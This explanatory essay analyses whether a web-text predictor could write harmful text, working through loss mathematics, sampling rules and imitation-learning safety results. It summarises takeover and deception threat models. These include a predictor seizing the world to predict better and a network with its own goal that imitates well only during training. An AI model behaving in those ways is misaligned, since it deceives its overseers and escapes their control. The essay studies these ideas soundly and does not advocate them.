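# How a model trained to predict web text could come to write harmful content

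## The claim that a text predictor writes only ordinary web text

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a piece of text. Developers build one from a neural network, a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values called weights. They show the network a great deal of existing text, much of it from the web, and adjust the weights until it predicts that text well. GPT-3, a well-known model built this way, was announced by the company OpenAI in May 2020. Given a few opening lines, it could continue a news story, a poem or computer code, although nobody had programmed it specifically to do any of these.

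By 2020, research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, had mostly been about agents. These were systems with goals and a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), and perhaps the ability to deceive their operators or talk their way out of confinement. That year, a reader who followed this work from some distance asked on an online forum what it had to do with GPT-3, a huge model that predicted text. The reader saw no goals or intentions in GPT-3 and no reason to expect any, and thought somebody would have to show that these concepts applied to it before the formal work on agents became relevant.

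One participant answered that much of the work does apply. They said that GPT-3 is far too limited to plot an escape, but that safety research exists to prepare for less limited systems. They added that theoretical work on the universal prior (an idealised method of prediction) suggests that this type of predictor could be catastrophic in the limit. Another participant disagreed, arguing that GPT-3 is good at producing text that would be "unsurprising to find on the internet", and that a larger model trained on more data would produce even less surprising text. On this view, any danger comes mostly from people, who might misuse the model or use it as the starting point for something with more dangerous behaviour. This participant was initially sceptical of arguments to the contrary, but admitted to not understanding them well.

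The part about larger models matters because many people in 2020 expected developers to build them. *Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay on what bigger networks make possible, predicted an interesting decade, depending on investment and the growth of computing power, but left open whether progress would level off or keep accelerating. If the sceptical view is right, models will imitate the web better in either case, but the kind of text they write will not change.

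The sceptic used a deliberately silly comparison to show what seemed wrong with the worry. In it, someone warns that a graphing calculator is safe only because it is too stupid to notice that killing its owner would help it multiply numbers, and that better calculators will therefore be deadly unless engineers align their goals first. This warning is flawed, probably because words like "goal" and "stupidity" do not fit a calculator. Talk about the dangers of GPT-3 might have the same flaw in a less obvious form.

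The respondent granted that the concern was reasonable but said that people understand calculators better than they understand GPT-3. Engineers wrote the calculator's routines, so they know that it carries out specific calculations and has almost no model of the world, and they know roughly how next year's calculator will differ. They also know how training adjusted GPT-3, but not what computation the resulting weights perform. That computation might include a model of the world or the pursuit of some goal, if not now then in a larger version. The respondent was fairly confident that enough training would produce a very good model of the world, but rather uncertain about goals.

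This answers the calculator comparison well, but it is a weaker answer to the claim about web text, which concerns the network's output and doesn't depend on any assumption about its design. If a network contains a detailed model of the world, or even something like a goal, but still gives every next word the probability it would have in web text, then its output is ordinary web text. Not knowing what happens inside the network matters only if the output might differ from web text somewhere. The respondent went on to say that it might, because infinitely many models of the world fit any given body of data equally well but give different predictions about what comes next.

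Another analogy from the same exchange came from farming. A breeder selects hens for egg production and ends up with hens that kill their cage-mates, plausibly because a bully gets more of the feed and so lays more eggs. Selecting for a result does not determine how the result comes about. The analogy fits text prediction imperfectly, because the breeder counts eggs and overlooks behaviour, whereas developers who train a text predictor measure its behaviour at every word by checking how closely its predictions follow the text. But they cannot measure how the network behaves on inputs they never try.

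*Is GPT-3 the death of the paperclip maximizer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave a different reason for reassurance. It discussed scenarios in which a powerful system pursues a goal without a good model of human psychology, intent and ethics, and causes a disaster that nobody intended. The standard example is a machine that turns everything into paperclips. The post took GPT-3, and the work that led up to it, as a strong indication that such scenarios are not particularly difficult to avoid. That claim concerns what a network could learn about people. The claim that a text predictor writes only ordinary web text is independent of it, and would hold even for a predictor that understood people badly, provided that its output matched their writing.

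### How a base model produces text

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In training, the network receives a passage from the corpus (the collection of training text) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes the prediction loss, a penalty that is high when the network gave the actual next token a low probability. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats this over the whole corpus. A model with only this training is called a base model.

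During this training, the correct answer is always a token that already appears in someone's text, and the network writes nothing of its own. The 2020 exchange described GPT-3 as "positively reinforced" for correct predictions, which is fair shorthand, but no judge read text that GPT-3 had written and rewarded the best of it.

Once training ends, the weights no longer change, and they define a rule that turns any input into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call this rule the policy, a term from the study of agents, but a policy in this sense need not involve any aim.

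A policy yields only probabilities, so a program generates text from it by sampling. The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the input, and runs the network again on the longer input, repeating these steps until it has a whole document. If the policy gives "mat" a probability of 0.4 and "floor" a probability of 0.15 after "The cat sat on the", about forty of a hundred runs will continue with "mat" and about fifteen with "floor".

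Conjecture, an AI safety company, published an account that treats this process as simulation. On this account, the training objective is to predict correctly how any given opening would continue in the training distribution, which is the mix of texts, with their frequencies, that supplies the training data. Repeated sampling then extends the text, much as the laws of physics carry a physical situation forward. Those laws apply equally to rocks and to people with very different plans, but have no plans themselves. A text predictor could likewise continue a villain's monologue without having any of the villain's aims. This supports the sceptical view, since it explains how something without goals can produce talk of goals. But the account describes what training aims for, which a trained model may not achieve.

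The 2020 exchange contains an example of such talk. Somebody prompted GPT-3 to write about itself and selected from the results. The text's first-person narrator says it has learned to produce empty rhetoric, and soon afterwards says it has just lied. One could read this as a confession, but a person inventing a piece in a machine's voice might write roughly the same thing, and a model that matches human writing would produce it after a suitable opening. The text therefore does little to show whether the network that produced it was deceptive or had no aims at all.

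### The argument as a list of premises

With this vocabulary the sceptic's argument looks like this:

1. Training makes the network's predictions match the corpus.
2. The match also holds on new inputs, which the corpus does not contain.
3. The model's text comes from sampling those predictions.
4. The text in the corpus is harmless.
5. Nothing changes the model after its training on the corpus.

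It follows that the model writes harmless text. Sceptics in 2020 made a weaker claim, since misuse was a recognized concern from the start. The longer version of the argument is useful because it shows where a critic could object.

If the predictions match perfectly on every input and sampling is faithful to them, part of the argument is simple arithmetic. Let H be any set of texts, for instance all documents that contain a working computer virus. The model then writes a member of H exactly as often as the training distribution contains one:

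P_model(H) = P_web(H)

If one web document in ten million belongs to H, a million documents from the model will include an average of 0.1 documents from H. The equation doesn't include the size of the network, and a better predictor only brings the model's frequency of H closer to the web's.

The same equation holds when someone gives the model an opening text, or prompt, except that both sides now cover only the documents that begin with that text. This can change the numbers enormously. Virus code is a tiny share of the web but a much larger share of documents whose first line announces virus code. Steering a model by its opening text is called conditioning. Because users can do this, the low frequency of harmful content across the whole web gives little assurance about what a determined user might obtain.

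The best-supported premise is that training makes the model match the corpus, because gradient descent optimizes for this match and developers can measure how close it is. The match is never perfect, so the equation above holds only approximately for any real model. The premise about sampling describes the program around the network, and it is true for a plain base model.

The premise that the network matches the web's frequencies is harder to apply to new inputs. Very few web pages, perhaps none, contain the exact text "if we sort the list [3,1,2,2] we get [1,", so the corpus has no frequencies for the network to match. A successful prediction here is presumably "2", which a competent writer would have put next. So the premise is really about how the web *would* have continued if somebody had begun a page this way. That question has a clear answer for a sorted list, but it may have none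 for a sufficiently strange opening, and then it is unclear what would count as a match.

Web text includes threats, frauds and malicious code, so the premise that it is harmless is false. An accurate predictor will reproduce all of these at roughly their usual rate. A weaker claim, that the model adds no danger beyond what is already on the web, is more plausible. However, a model that writes only what people write, but much faster and in any quantity, could cause harm that those people could not, even if no single text were surprising.

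The original GPT-3 was a base model, meaning it was trained only to predict text, so the premise held for it. The premise fails for the assistants most people use now, because their developers add two kinds of training after the prediction stage. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In outcome training, the model writes its own text and receives a reward for the result.

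Leaving those later stages aside, a pure predictor would break the pattern only if gradient descent settled on weights that predict the corpus well but, on some input that people actually supply, give a high probability to text that would not have followed it on the web. It is easy to say that this could happen, but much harder to say when it would and what the text would be. A contributor to a related discussion thought it ferociously difficult to get from the fact that training selected a policy by its loss to any guarantee about the policy's general behaviour. Without such a step, nobody can prove that the network is either harmless or harmful on untried inputs.

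### Three outcomes

People who argue about whether a text predictor could write harmful text often have different kinds in mind, and the premises protect against some kinds much more than others.

Ordinary harmful text is writing that hurts or misleads its readers and is of a kind people already put on the web. A mild example is a page that confidently recommends a hiccup cure that doesn't work. If the training corpus contains such pages, a model can produce similar ones even when nothing has gone wrong in training.

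A dangerous artefact is text that works as a means of serious harm, such as functioning malicious code or a workable plan. Text can resemble a working artefact and still fail. For example, a harmless script that renames photographs by date may look like many working scripts but fail because of one wrong character. A model could therefore be very good at producing text that looks like a dangerous artefact but poor at producing one that works, and evidence about the first ability does not settle whether it has the second.

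A network chooses text for its effects when it selects the text because it has computed that the text would bring something about. For example, a network might end a pancake recipe with the question "Want to know my secret topping?" because it has computed that readers will then ask for another recipe, and further requests serve some objective that it computes with. A plain predictor might end the recipe with the same question because food blogs do. Nobody could tell from that page alone which network wrote it. But if readers stopped responding to the question, and the network's input contained that information, the goal-directed network would drop the question, while the predictor would keep it for as long as food blogs written in those circumstances did.

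The calculator comparison is relevant only to text chosen for its effects. It may well be a mistake to ascribe goals to a text predictor, but a network doesn't need goals to write a useless cure for hiccups or a script that runs.

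## What the prediction loss pushes the network to do, and what it leaves alone

The sceptic's best-supported premise is that training makes a network's predictions match the corpus. The prediction loss produces this match, but its formula shows that it does so much more strongly in some places than in others.

### The loss and its two parts

At each position in the corpus, the prediction loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the actual next token. If that probability was 1, the loss is zero. If it was 0.5, the loss is 0.693, and if it was 0.01, the loss is 4.605. These losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The corpus loss is the average over all positions.

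The loss depends only on the probabilities the network predicts at positions in the corpus. Two settings of the weights that give the same probabilities there have the same loss, even if they behave very differently on other inputs.

A network needs more than good grammar to reach a low loss. *Language Models*, by Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, gives the example of a sentence about the year in which the Second Continental Congress signed the Declaration of Independence. "1501" would be a fluent ending, but most writers put "1776", so a network can predict this sentence well only if its weights somehow encode the date. However, Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that no term in the training objective refers to the world, so a high probability means that a text is typical, not that it is correct. If most pages gave the wrong year, gradient descent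 would favour the wrong year. The objective has no term for harm either, so if a threat usually follows a certain opening, gradient descent raises the probability of the threat just as it raises the probability of "1776".

Some of the loss is unavoidable, because people continue the same words in different ways. Take an input that occurs many times in the corpus. Let q(v) be the fraction of those occurrences in which token v comes next, and p(v) the probability that the network gives to v. The average loss after this input is

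−Σ q(v) log p(v) = −Σ q(v) log q(v) + Σ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)]

where each sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the next token is and does not depend on the network. The second is the KL divergence from the text to the model, the extra loss from predicting with p when the text follows q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. Gradient descent can't change the entropy, so it can lower the loss only by lowering the KL divergence.

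In *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, Thrampoulidis (2024) applies this split to a whole training set by grouping identical inputs. The total loss is then an average over distinct inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, so a common phrase counts for much more than a rare one.

Suppose that in a corpus of recipes, the next word after "two cups of" is "flour" 60% of the time, "sugar" 30% and "water" 10%, and that each of these words is a single token. The network gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. It spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over a thousand other words that never follow this phrase in the corpus. Its average loss here is

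−0.6 log 0.5 − 0.3 log 0.3 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 1.007 nats

The entropy is 0.898 nats, so even a perfect predictor would have that much loss. The other 0.109 nats are avoidable and come entirely from the term for flour, 0.6 log (0.6 / 0.5) = 0.109. The terms for the thousand other words are zero, because a KL term is zero wherever the true distribution gives zero probability. Those words raise the loss only by taking up probability that flour should have had.

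Nobody can do this calculation for web text in general, because most long inputs occur only once, so the corpus contains only one continuation for each. Developers can measure the total loss on fresh text, but they don't know how much of it is entropy.

### How a training step changes the scores

The network does not output probabilities directly. For every token v in the vocabulary it computes a score z(v), which can be any number, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

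p(v) = exp z(v) / Σ exp z(u)

Substituting this into the loss gives

loss = log Σ exp z(u) − Σ q(v) z(v)

The derivative of the first term with respect to the score of one token k is exp z(k) / Σ exp z(u), which is just p(k). The derivative of the second sum is q(k). The gradient on the score of token k is therefore

p(k) − q(k)

or the predicted probability minus the observed frequency. Gradient descent moves each score the opposite way, so a score goes up if the network predicts the token too rarely and down if it predicts the token too often.

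At any position in the corpus, the next token has a frequency of 1 and every other token has a frequency of 0. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, describes the gap between these frequencies and the model's predicted probabilities as a force that pulls the prediction towards the right answer. An occurrence of "two cups of sugar" therefore raises the predicted probability of "sugar" and lowers that of "flour", even though "flour" is more common overall. Over many occurrences, these pulls average out to the formula above.

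If the training program could adjust the scores directly, one step of size 1 on the recipe example would have this effect:

| Next word | Frequency in corpus | Model before | Gradient on score | Model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flour | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.525 |
| sugar | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.285 |
| water | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 other words | 0 | 0.1 in total | +0.0001 each | 0.095 in total |

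The loss falls from 1.007 to 0.999 nats. Flour gains probability, and because probabilities must add up to 1, everything else loses some. That includes sugar and water, even though their scores stay the same and the network was already predicting them correctly. Later steps will raise sugar and water again, because their probabilities are now below their frequencies.

The thousand other words also lose probability, almost entirely because "flour" gains it, since the step lowers each of their scores by only 0.0001. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) makes the same point by rewriting prediction training as a kind of reward training, in which the correct token earns a positive reward and every other token earns zero. Wrong tokens lose probability only because all the probabilities must sum to 1. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, often penalises bad choices explicitly.

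### Text that never follows an input

Suppose that after some input the network puts a total probability of ε on continuations that never occur there, and divides the rest among the real continuations in the right proportions. Then p(v) = (1 − ε) q(v) for every real continuation, and

KL divergence = −log (1 − ε) ≈ ε when ε is small

So an ε of 0.001 raises the loss by about a thousandth of a nat, and an ε of one in a million by about a millionth. In the recipe example ε was 0.1, which would raise the loss by at least 0.105 nats. The actual increase was slightly higher because all the missing probability came from flour.

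The pressure against an unwanted continuation also weakens as the continuation becomes less likely. If an unwanted token has probability ε, the gradient on its score is also ε. Halving a small probability requires the score to drop by about 0.69 relative to the others. With a step size of 1, that takes fewer than ten steps from a probability of 0.1, several hundred from 0.001, and several hundred thousand from one in a million. Real training runs won't follow these numbers, partly because they commonly use methods such as Adam that adapt the step size for each weight. But each weight affects the scores of many tokens, so an unlikely token's contribution to the gradient is probably still small compared with that of likelier ones.

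No token's probability can reach zero, because the softmax gives only positive probabilities when the scores are finite. Thrampoulidis shows that the loss therefore stays above the entropy if some tokens never follow some input in the training data. In a simplified model where only the last layer is trained and has enough weights, gradient descent brings the loss ever closer to the entropy while the weights grow without limit, but real training stops after a finite number of steps.

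The opposite mistake, giving too little probability to a word that does come next, adds much more to the loss. If "water" comes next and the network gave it a probability of 0.001, the loss on that occurrence is 6.9 nats. At one in a million it is 13.8 nats, and there is no upper limit. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, argue that this is why networks keep a little probability on words that might unexpectedly turn up. They suggest thinking of a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and something close to a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. They acknowledge that this is an idealisation, and a real network's errors are presumably more structured, but it helps explain why many systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling.

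Some of this hedging is good prediction. Aboulalaâ considers why developers don't just use the corpus's own frequencies, and the main reason is that any new text would then have a probability of zero. But the loss on the corpus is the same whether the model assigns ε to sentences that nobody happens to have written yet or to sentences that nobody would ever write. Only the way a network generalises can separate the two, and some evidence suggests that it does so imperfectly. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) tested models on artificial languages and found that they gave too little probability to rare sequences, even with more training data, but did not give too much to common ones. The missing probability must have gone to other sequences, possibly ones that the language would hardly ever produce.

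On its own, this is weak evidence for danger. A low avoidable loss limits ε. After "two cups of", for example, a network with 0.109 avoidable nats can put at most about 10% of its probability on continuations that never occur. Most of that probability is probably on misplaced words. But small probabilities for each token can add up over a long text. The loss also doesn't depend on which continuations make up ε, so it would be the same whether they were gibberish or the beginnings of something dangerous.

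### Inputs that never occur

The loss weights each input by how often it occurs, so an input that never occurs has zero weight. The network's output on that input doesn't affect the loss, so the input produces no gradient.

Very rare inputs have almost no effect on the average loss. If an input accounts for one position in ten million, and the network gives the right continuation a probability of only 0.01, this adds less than half a millionth of a nat. Training seldom reaches such an input, but when it does, the correction is as strong as for a common input with the same error, because the gradient at a single position does not depend on how common the input is.

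A network has to use the same weights for many inputs, so training also affects its predictions for inputs that the corpus does not contain. There are too many possible long inputs to store scores for each one separately. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible inputs of just three tokens, and GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. If a program could keep a separate list of scores for every possible input, training would never change the list for an input outside the corpus, and the program would keep giving the probabilities it started with.

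The last layer of the network shows how this works. In Aboulalaâ's description, the earlier layers turn the input into a list of some thousands of numbers, a vector h. Each token v has its own vector u(v) of the same length, and its score is the inner product of the two:

z(v) = h · u(v)

The gradient on the vector for flour is the gradient on flour's score multiplied by h. In the recipe example, a step of size η therefore adds 0.1 η h to u(flour). Take another input that isn't in the corpus, perhaps "three heaped cups of", and call its vector h′. The step changes flour's score after this other input by

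0.1 η (h · h′)

If the earlier layers give the two inputs similar vectors, the inner product is large and positive, so flour's score also rises after "three heaped cups of". The score does not change if the vectors are at right angles, and it falls if they point in roughly opposite directions.

The earlier layers share their weights as well, and Ren derives a formula that covers the whole network for a small step. Suppose the program takes a step on one example and then looks at another. The logarithms of the probabilities on the other example change by approximately

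−η A K G

G is p − q, the gap between the prediction and the target on the training example. K measures how similarly the weights influence the scores on the two examples. A adjusts the result so the probabilities still add up to 1.

Ren tried this on a network that reads handwritten digits. After a training step on an image of a 4, the network also gave "4" more probability when shown an image of a 9, while its predictions for an image of a 0 hardly changed. Nobody had trained it to read a 9 as a 4, but the two digits look alike, so training on one also changed the predictions for the other. The effect built up during training and gradually vanished as the network approached convergence, presumably because the training set also contained correctly labelled 9s. An input that never occurs in training would not get that correction.

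Some evidence suggests that the formula is useful for language models too, at least during fine-tuning. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the quantity corresponding to K changes during fine-tuning but its directional structure stays very stable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too many requests, uses the formula to study how training on one prompt affects the response to another. It considers only the first token of the response to keep the mathematics manageable.

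Shared weights therefore constrain what a network does on new inputs, often in a sensible way. A network with enough weights can fit its corpus equally well in infinitely many ways, but the choice among them isn't random. Thrampoulidis proves for the simplified model that gradient descent always heads in the same direction, the one that separates by the widest margin the tokens that follow each input from those that don't. This is a reason to expect some regularity on new inputs, but it doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The simplest way to meet the proof's conditions is to make h longer than the number of distinct inputs in the corpus, but in real language models it is far shorter. The paper also leaves generalisation to future work.

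Some real models contain tokens that were barely trained as inputs. Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the network, often using different text, so it can include tokens that almost never occur in the training data. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) looked for such tokens by examining the weights, then tested the candidates with repetitive prompts that should have made the model output them. The tokens that models failed to output typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. GPT-J, which reuses an older model's vocabulary, failed to output 200 of the 999 tokens tested. GPT-NeoX, whose developers built its vocabulary from the dataset they trained it on, failed to output only 10 of 993.

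Training slightly lowers the score of a token that never occurs at every position in the corpus. These changes add up in the one vector that the network uses to score the token, so its score reliably ends up very low. Many models use a separate vector to read the token as input, and the prediction loss never trains that vector. It stays near its small starting value, or gradually shrinks towards zero if training includes weight decay. If somebody then puts the token in a prompt, the model may respond with garbled or invented text.

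Training is good at suppressing a word that is wrong everywhere, because the many small pushes against it add up. It should be less good at suppressing a combination of common words that is wrong only after one particular input, so unwanted continuations of that kind are the greater concern.

### Four ways to harmful output

Harmful text could come directly from the data. If 2% of the replies to a certain kind of post are threats, gradient descent raises the model's probability of a threat until it reaches 2%, and lowers it only when it is above 2%.

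Harmful text could also be the right prediction even if the corpus contains no such text. A prompt might begin a new document whose continuation is fairly clear from existing ones. The shared weights that let a network continue "three heaped cups of" might also let it finish an unfamiliar piece of malicious code, if it had learned enough about programming. A better predictor would be more dangerous in this case, because the danger would come from good generalisation.

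For inputs on which training provided little or no correction, the network's output depends on which training inputs it processes in a similar way. The output could be sensible, meaningless or harmful. The loss alone gives no particular reason to expect harm, so predicting harm also requires an argument about what kind of network gradient descent tends to find.

Finally, later training could reward harmful text. Outcome training replaces the observed frequencies with a reward, which can penalise harmful text much more directly than prediction training does, but can also reinforce it. Prediction training might leave some harmful continuation at a probability of one in a million, with almost no pressure to reduce it further. If the model writes that continuation during outcome training and receives a high reward, the continuation becomes more likely, no matter how rare it is on the web.

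## From single-token predictions to whole documents

The prediction loss scores one token at a time, and everything before that token is human writing. When a program samples a document, the network's input instead includes tokens it produced itself. The sceptic's claim is about the finished document, so the sceptic must also show that good predictions of single tokens lead to ordinary documents.

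### The argument from good imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025) take an ambitious version of this step in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, which concerns human extinction. An imitation learner learns from records of human behaviour to predict what a person would do next. A base model is an imitation learner whose actions are words.

Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, let alone killed everyone, and that very few people who gained such control would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitator, easy to tell apart from any person. But an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well. They conclude that anyone who predicts extinction from imitators needs a careful argument for every step, and they reply to six attempts at such an argument.

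Two of these arguments come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In 2008 he suggested that a very good predictor has to decide where to direct its attention, and that the part making these decisions might take over the world to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's decisions have only ever affected the computation behind a prediction, so the simplest model of their effects would exclude the outside world. In 2023 Yudkowsky added that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that human planning is rather lazy, and that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. A predictor might compute which emails would get a factory to build computers, but nobody has explained why any part of it would send them.

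In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that a predictor might take seriously the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data. These beings could then slip in well-timed mistakes that serve their own interests. The reply is that a hypothesis describing the data directly, without the beings, is simpler and fits equally well.

David Krueger argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that a flexible model trained to imitate human decisions should recover something like the planning process behind them. Cohen and Hutter interpret the worry as being that "achieve X" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so the model might plan far better than people do. They answer that even very thorough human work looks nothing like taking over the world to guarantee success, and that a system clever enough to take over the world could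 surely tell the difference.

In Gwern Branwen's 2022 story, a model comes to treat its own recent text as part of a tale about a superintelligent AI, and continues the tale. Cohen and Hutter think this would need a prompt that deliberately starts such a tale. Even then, the model would be imitating a human author, who wouldn't know how to take over the world, so the tale would contain no working plan. The last objection, from Hubinger and colleagues (2019), is that a network could have a goal of its own and imitate well only during training. The reply is that a predictor has little reason to form the beliefs this requires, and that gradient descent would tend to gradually remove a part that only lets the imitation go ahead.

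These replies weaken the particular stories more than they support the premise that an advanced imitator imitates well. A network can imitate well on average and still do badly in a rare situation. The observation that no human has gained total control is also somewhat ambiguous, because people may have lacked the ability more than the desire. An imitator of ambitious people that ran much faster than they do, or in thousands of copies, might succeed where they failed. The conclusion is also only about extinction, so it doesn't cover ordinary harmful text.

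### An imitator that asks for help

A theorem supports part of the argument, although it applies to an unusual kind of imitator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a system that starts with a list of candidate models of the person it copies, and raises the weight of candidates that predict the person well. At every step, the system gives each action the lowest probability that any of the highest-weighted candidates gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks the person to choose.

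In the paper's toy example, the person recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, who quit if the recommendations clearly stop suiting them. The imitator had about half a million candidates to choose from. At one point the leading candidates gave a certain recommendation probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44, so the imitator used the lowest, 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. A client needed a recommendation in roughly three steps out of eight, and the imitator asked for help in about 4% of those steps.

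Because the imitator uses the lowest probability among the leading candidates, it is no more likely than the person to choose any given action, as long as the correct candidate is among them. It therefore never takes an action the person would never take. If the person would take an action 1% of the time, the imitator chooses it at most 1% of the time. The person may also choose that action when the imitator asks for help. If it asks 10% of the time, the total is at most 1.1%.

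Small excesses like this can multiply over many steps. The theorem, which Cohen and colleagues call Preserving Unlikeliness, limits how far they can go. Let B be some bad event within the first t steps. For very unlikely events the bound is roughly

P_imitator(B) ≤ C t² / (log [1 / P_person(B)])³

where C depends on the number of possible actions, the initial weight of the correct candidate, and the cut-off that decides which candidates count as leading. The less likely the event would have been with the person acting throughout, the lower the bound.

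The result depends on several assumptions:

- One of the candidates must describe the person exactly.
- The person must remain available to answer.
- The world and the person must respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.
- The cut-off must be well below the initial weight of the correct candidate, which nobody knows in advance.

Cohen and colleagues name the first and last of these as the main weaknesses. The bound also applies only when the correct candidate stays among the leading ones throughout, though this is very likely with a good cut-off.

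The bound also falls very slowly. If the candidates in the restaurant example start with equal weights, C is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The bound then drops below 1 only for events that the person would cause with probability below about exp(−6 × 10¹⁹). The imitator did far better in practice, so the bound is probably very loose, but the bound provides almost no assurance about events that are merely rare.

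Unlike the imitator that Cohen and colleagues study, a base model doesn't ask for help, and its training doesn't select the lowest of several probabilities. Cohen and colleagues bound the KL divergence from the imitator to the person, which is large when the imitator does things that the person wouldn't do. Base-model training instead minimizes a prediction loss that contains the divergence from human text to the model, which is large when the model assigns low probability to things that people write.

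Cohen's later work gives another reason to have an imitator ask for help. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that pursue a reward while staying close to a predictor of acceptable behaviour. When an ordinary predictor is uncertain, it leaves some probability on unlikely actions, which a reward-seeking system can exploit. Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the ordinary predictor with the imitator that asks for help.

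### What a low loss guarantees about a document

For an ordinary base model, the loss bounds how far the distribution of the model's documents can be from that of human documents. The KL divergence from human documents to the model's documents equals the sum, over all positions, of the average KL divergence for the next token when everything so far is human text. This sum is the avoidable loss per token multiplied by the length of the document.

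Now let H be a set of documents that no human would ever write, and let δ be the probability that the model writes one of them. By the same reasoning as for a token that never follows an input, the divergence must be at least −log (1 − δ), so

δ ≤ 1 − exp(−D)

If the avoidable loss is 0.01 nats per token, the bound grows with length like this:

| Tokens in the document | D in nats | Highest possible δ |
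|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.632 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.99995 |

For a document of 1,000 tokens (a page or two), the loss guarantees practically nothing. Keeping δ below 1% at that length would require an avoidable loss of about 0.00001 nats per token. Developers couldn't confirm that they had reached this figure, because they don't know how much of the measured loss is entropy.

A model can reach the bound. For example, a model could predict human text perfectly, except for a chance of about 1% at every token of starting something that no human would write. Its loss would be only 0.01 nats per token above the minimum, but within 1,000 tokens nearly every document it wrote would depart from human text. What it writes after that departure doesn't affect the loss.

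This bound is a worst case, not a forecast. A real network also makes many mundane errors, such as giving a reasonable word a probability of 0.2 when it should be 0.25. These account for some of the avoidable loss without producing anything a person wouldn't write. Dangerous text could reach the bound only if nearly every error led to danger, and there is no evidence that networks behave this way.

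Researchers studying imitation ran into the same problem before large language models existed. Suppose a program copies a driver over T steps and, at each step, makes an error with probability ε in situations the driver encounters. After one error, it may be in a situation the driver never faced, and every remaining step could go wrong. Cohen and colleagues recount a 2010 result that puts the limit at T²ε errors. With 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.0001, the limit is 100 errors, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't lead to more errors.

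*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) cites a more optimistic result, a proof that training with the prediction loss can avoid the amplification of errors entirely if some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution. In that case, D for the whole document presumably doesn't have to grow with the document's length. But probably no setting of a real network's weights reproduces human writing exactly, and the proof doesn't cover networks that fall short.

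### How a program chooses the next token

The sceptic's argument also depends on the program sampling faithfully from the predictions. Plain sampling does this, but many systems use another rule, which can change the text a great deal even when the predictions are perfect.

One common change is temperature. The program divides all the scores by a number T before applying the softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

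p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ p(u)^(1/T)

If flour, sugar and water have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A temperature of 2 changes them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so "two cups of" is always followed by "flour".

Always choosing the most likely token has an odd effect, which a biased coin can illustrate. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time and a predictor gives heads exactly that probability at every toss. Heads is always the more likely outcome, so a program that picks the most likely outcome 100 times in a row produces 100 heads. That is the most likely single sequence, about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails.

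But the run of all heads has a probability of only about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so someone tossing the coin would almost certainly never see it. About 1.4 × 10²⁸ different runs have exactly 60 heads, with a combined probability of about 8%, and about 97% of all runs have between 50 and 70 heads. The predictor is perfect, with a KL divergence of zero, so the strange output comes entirely from the rule for choosing. At a less extreme temperature of 0.5, the program would write about 69 heads on average.

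The rule for choosing tokens can make harmful text more or less common than it is on the web. Suppose 60% of the replies to a certain kind of post are threats, and the first word of a reply determines whether it is one. A program that always picks the most likely token would write only threats. If the figure were 40%, it would write none. Picking the best of many samples also changes how often each kind of text appears, by an amount that depends on how "best" is defined. So the model's frequency of harmful text matches the web's only when each token is drawn at random according to the model's predicted probabilities.

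Developers noticed early on that likely text can be bad text. *Interpretation Errors* (Holtzman, 2023), a thesis that includes work from 2020, describes experiments with GPT-2, the model before GPT-3. Holtzman gave GPT-2 an opening about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. He then used beam search, which looks for a likely document by keeping several partial texts and extending the most probable ones. With 32 partial texts, the output repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. With 64 or more, the search favored ending the text immediately.

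Part of the explanation is a feedback loop. Each time a phrase such as "I don't know" was repeated, GPT-2 gave it a higher probability. Holtzman found this for the vast majority of phrases he tried, even randomly generated ones. A program that searches for likely text can therefore easily get stuck repeating a phrase. Human text, by contrast, keeps alternating between likely and unlikely words.

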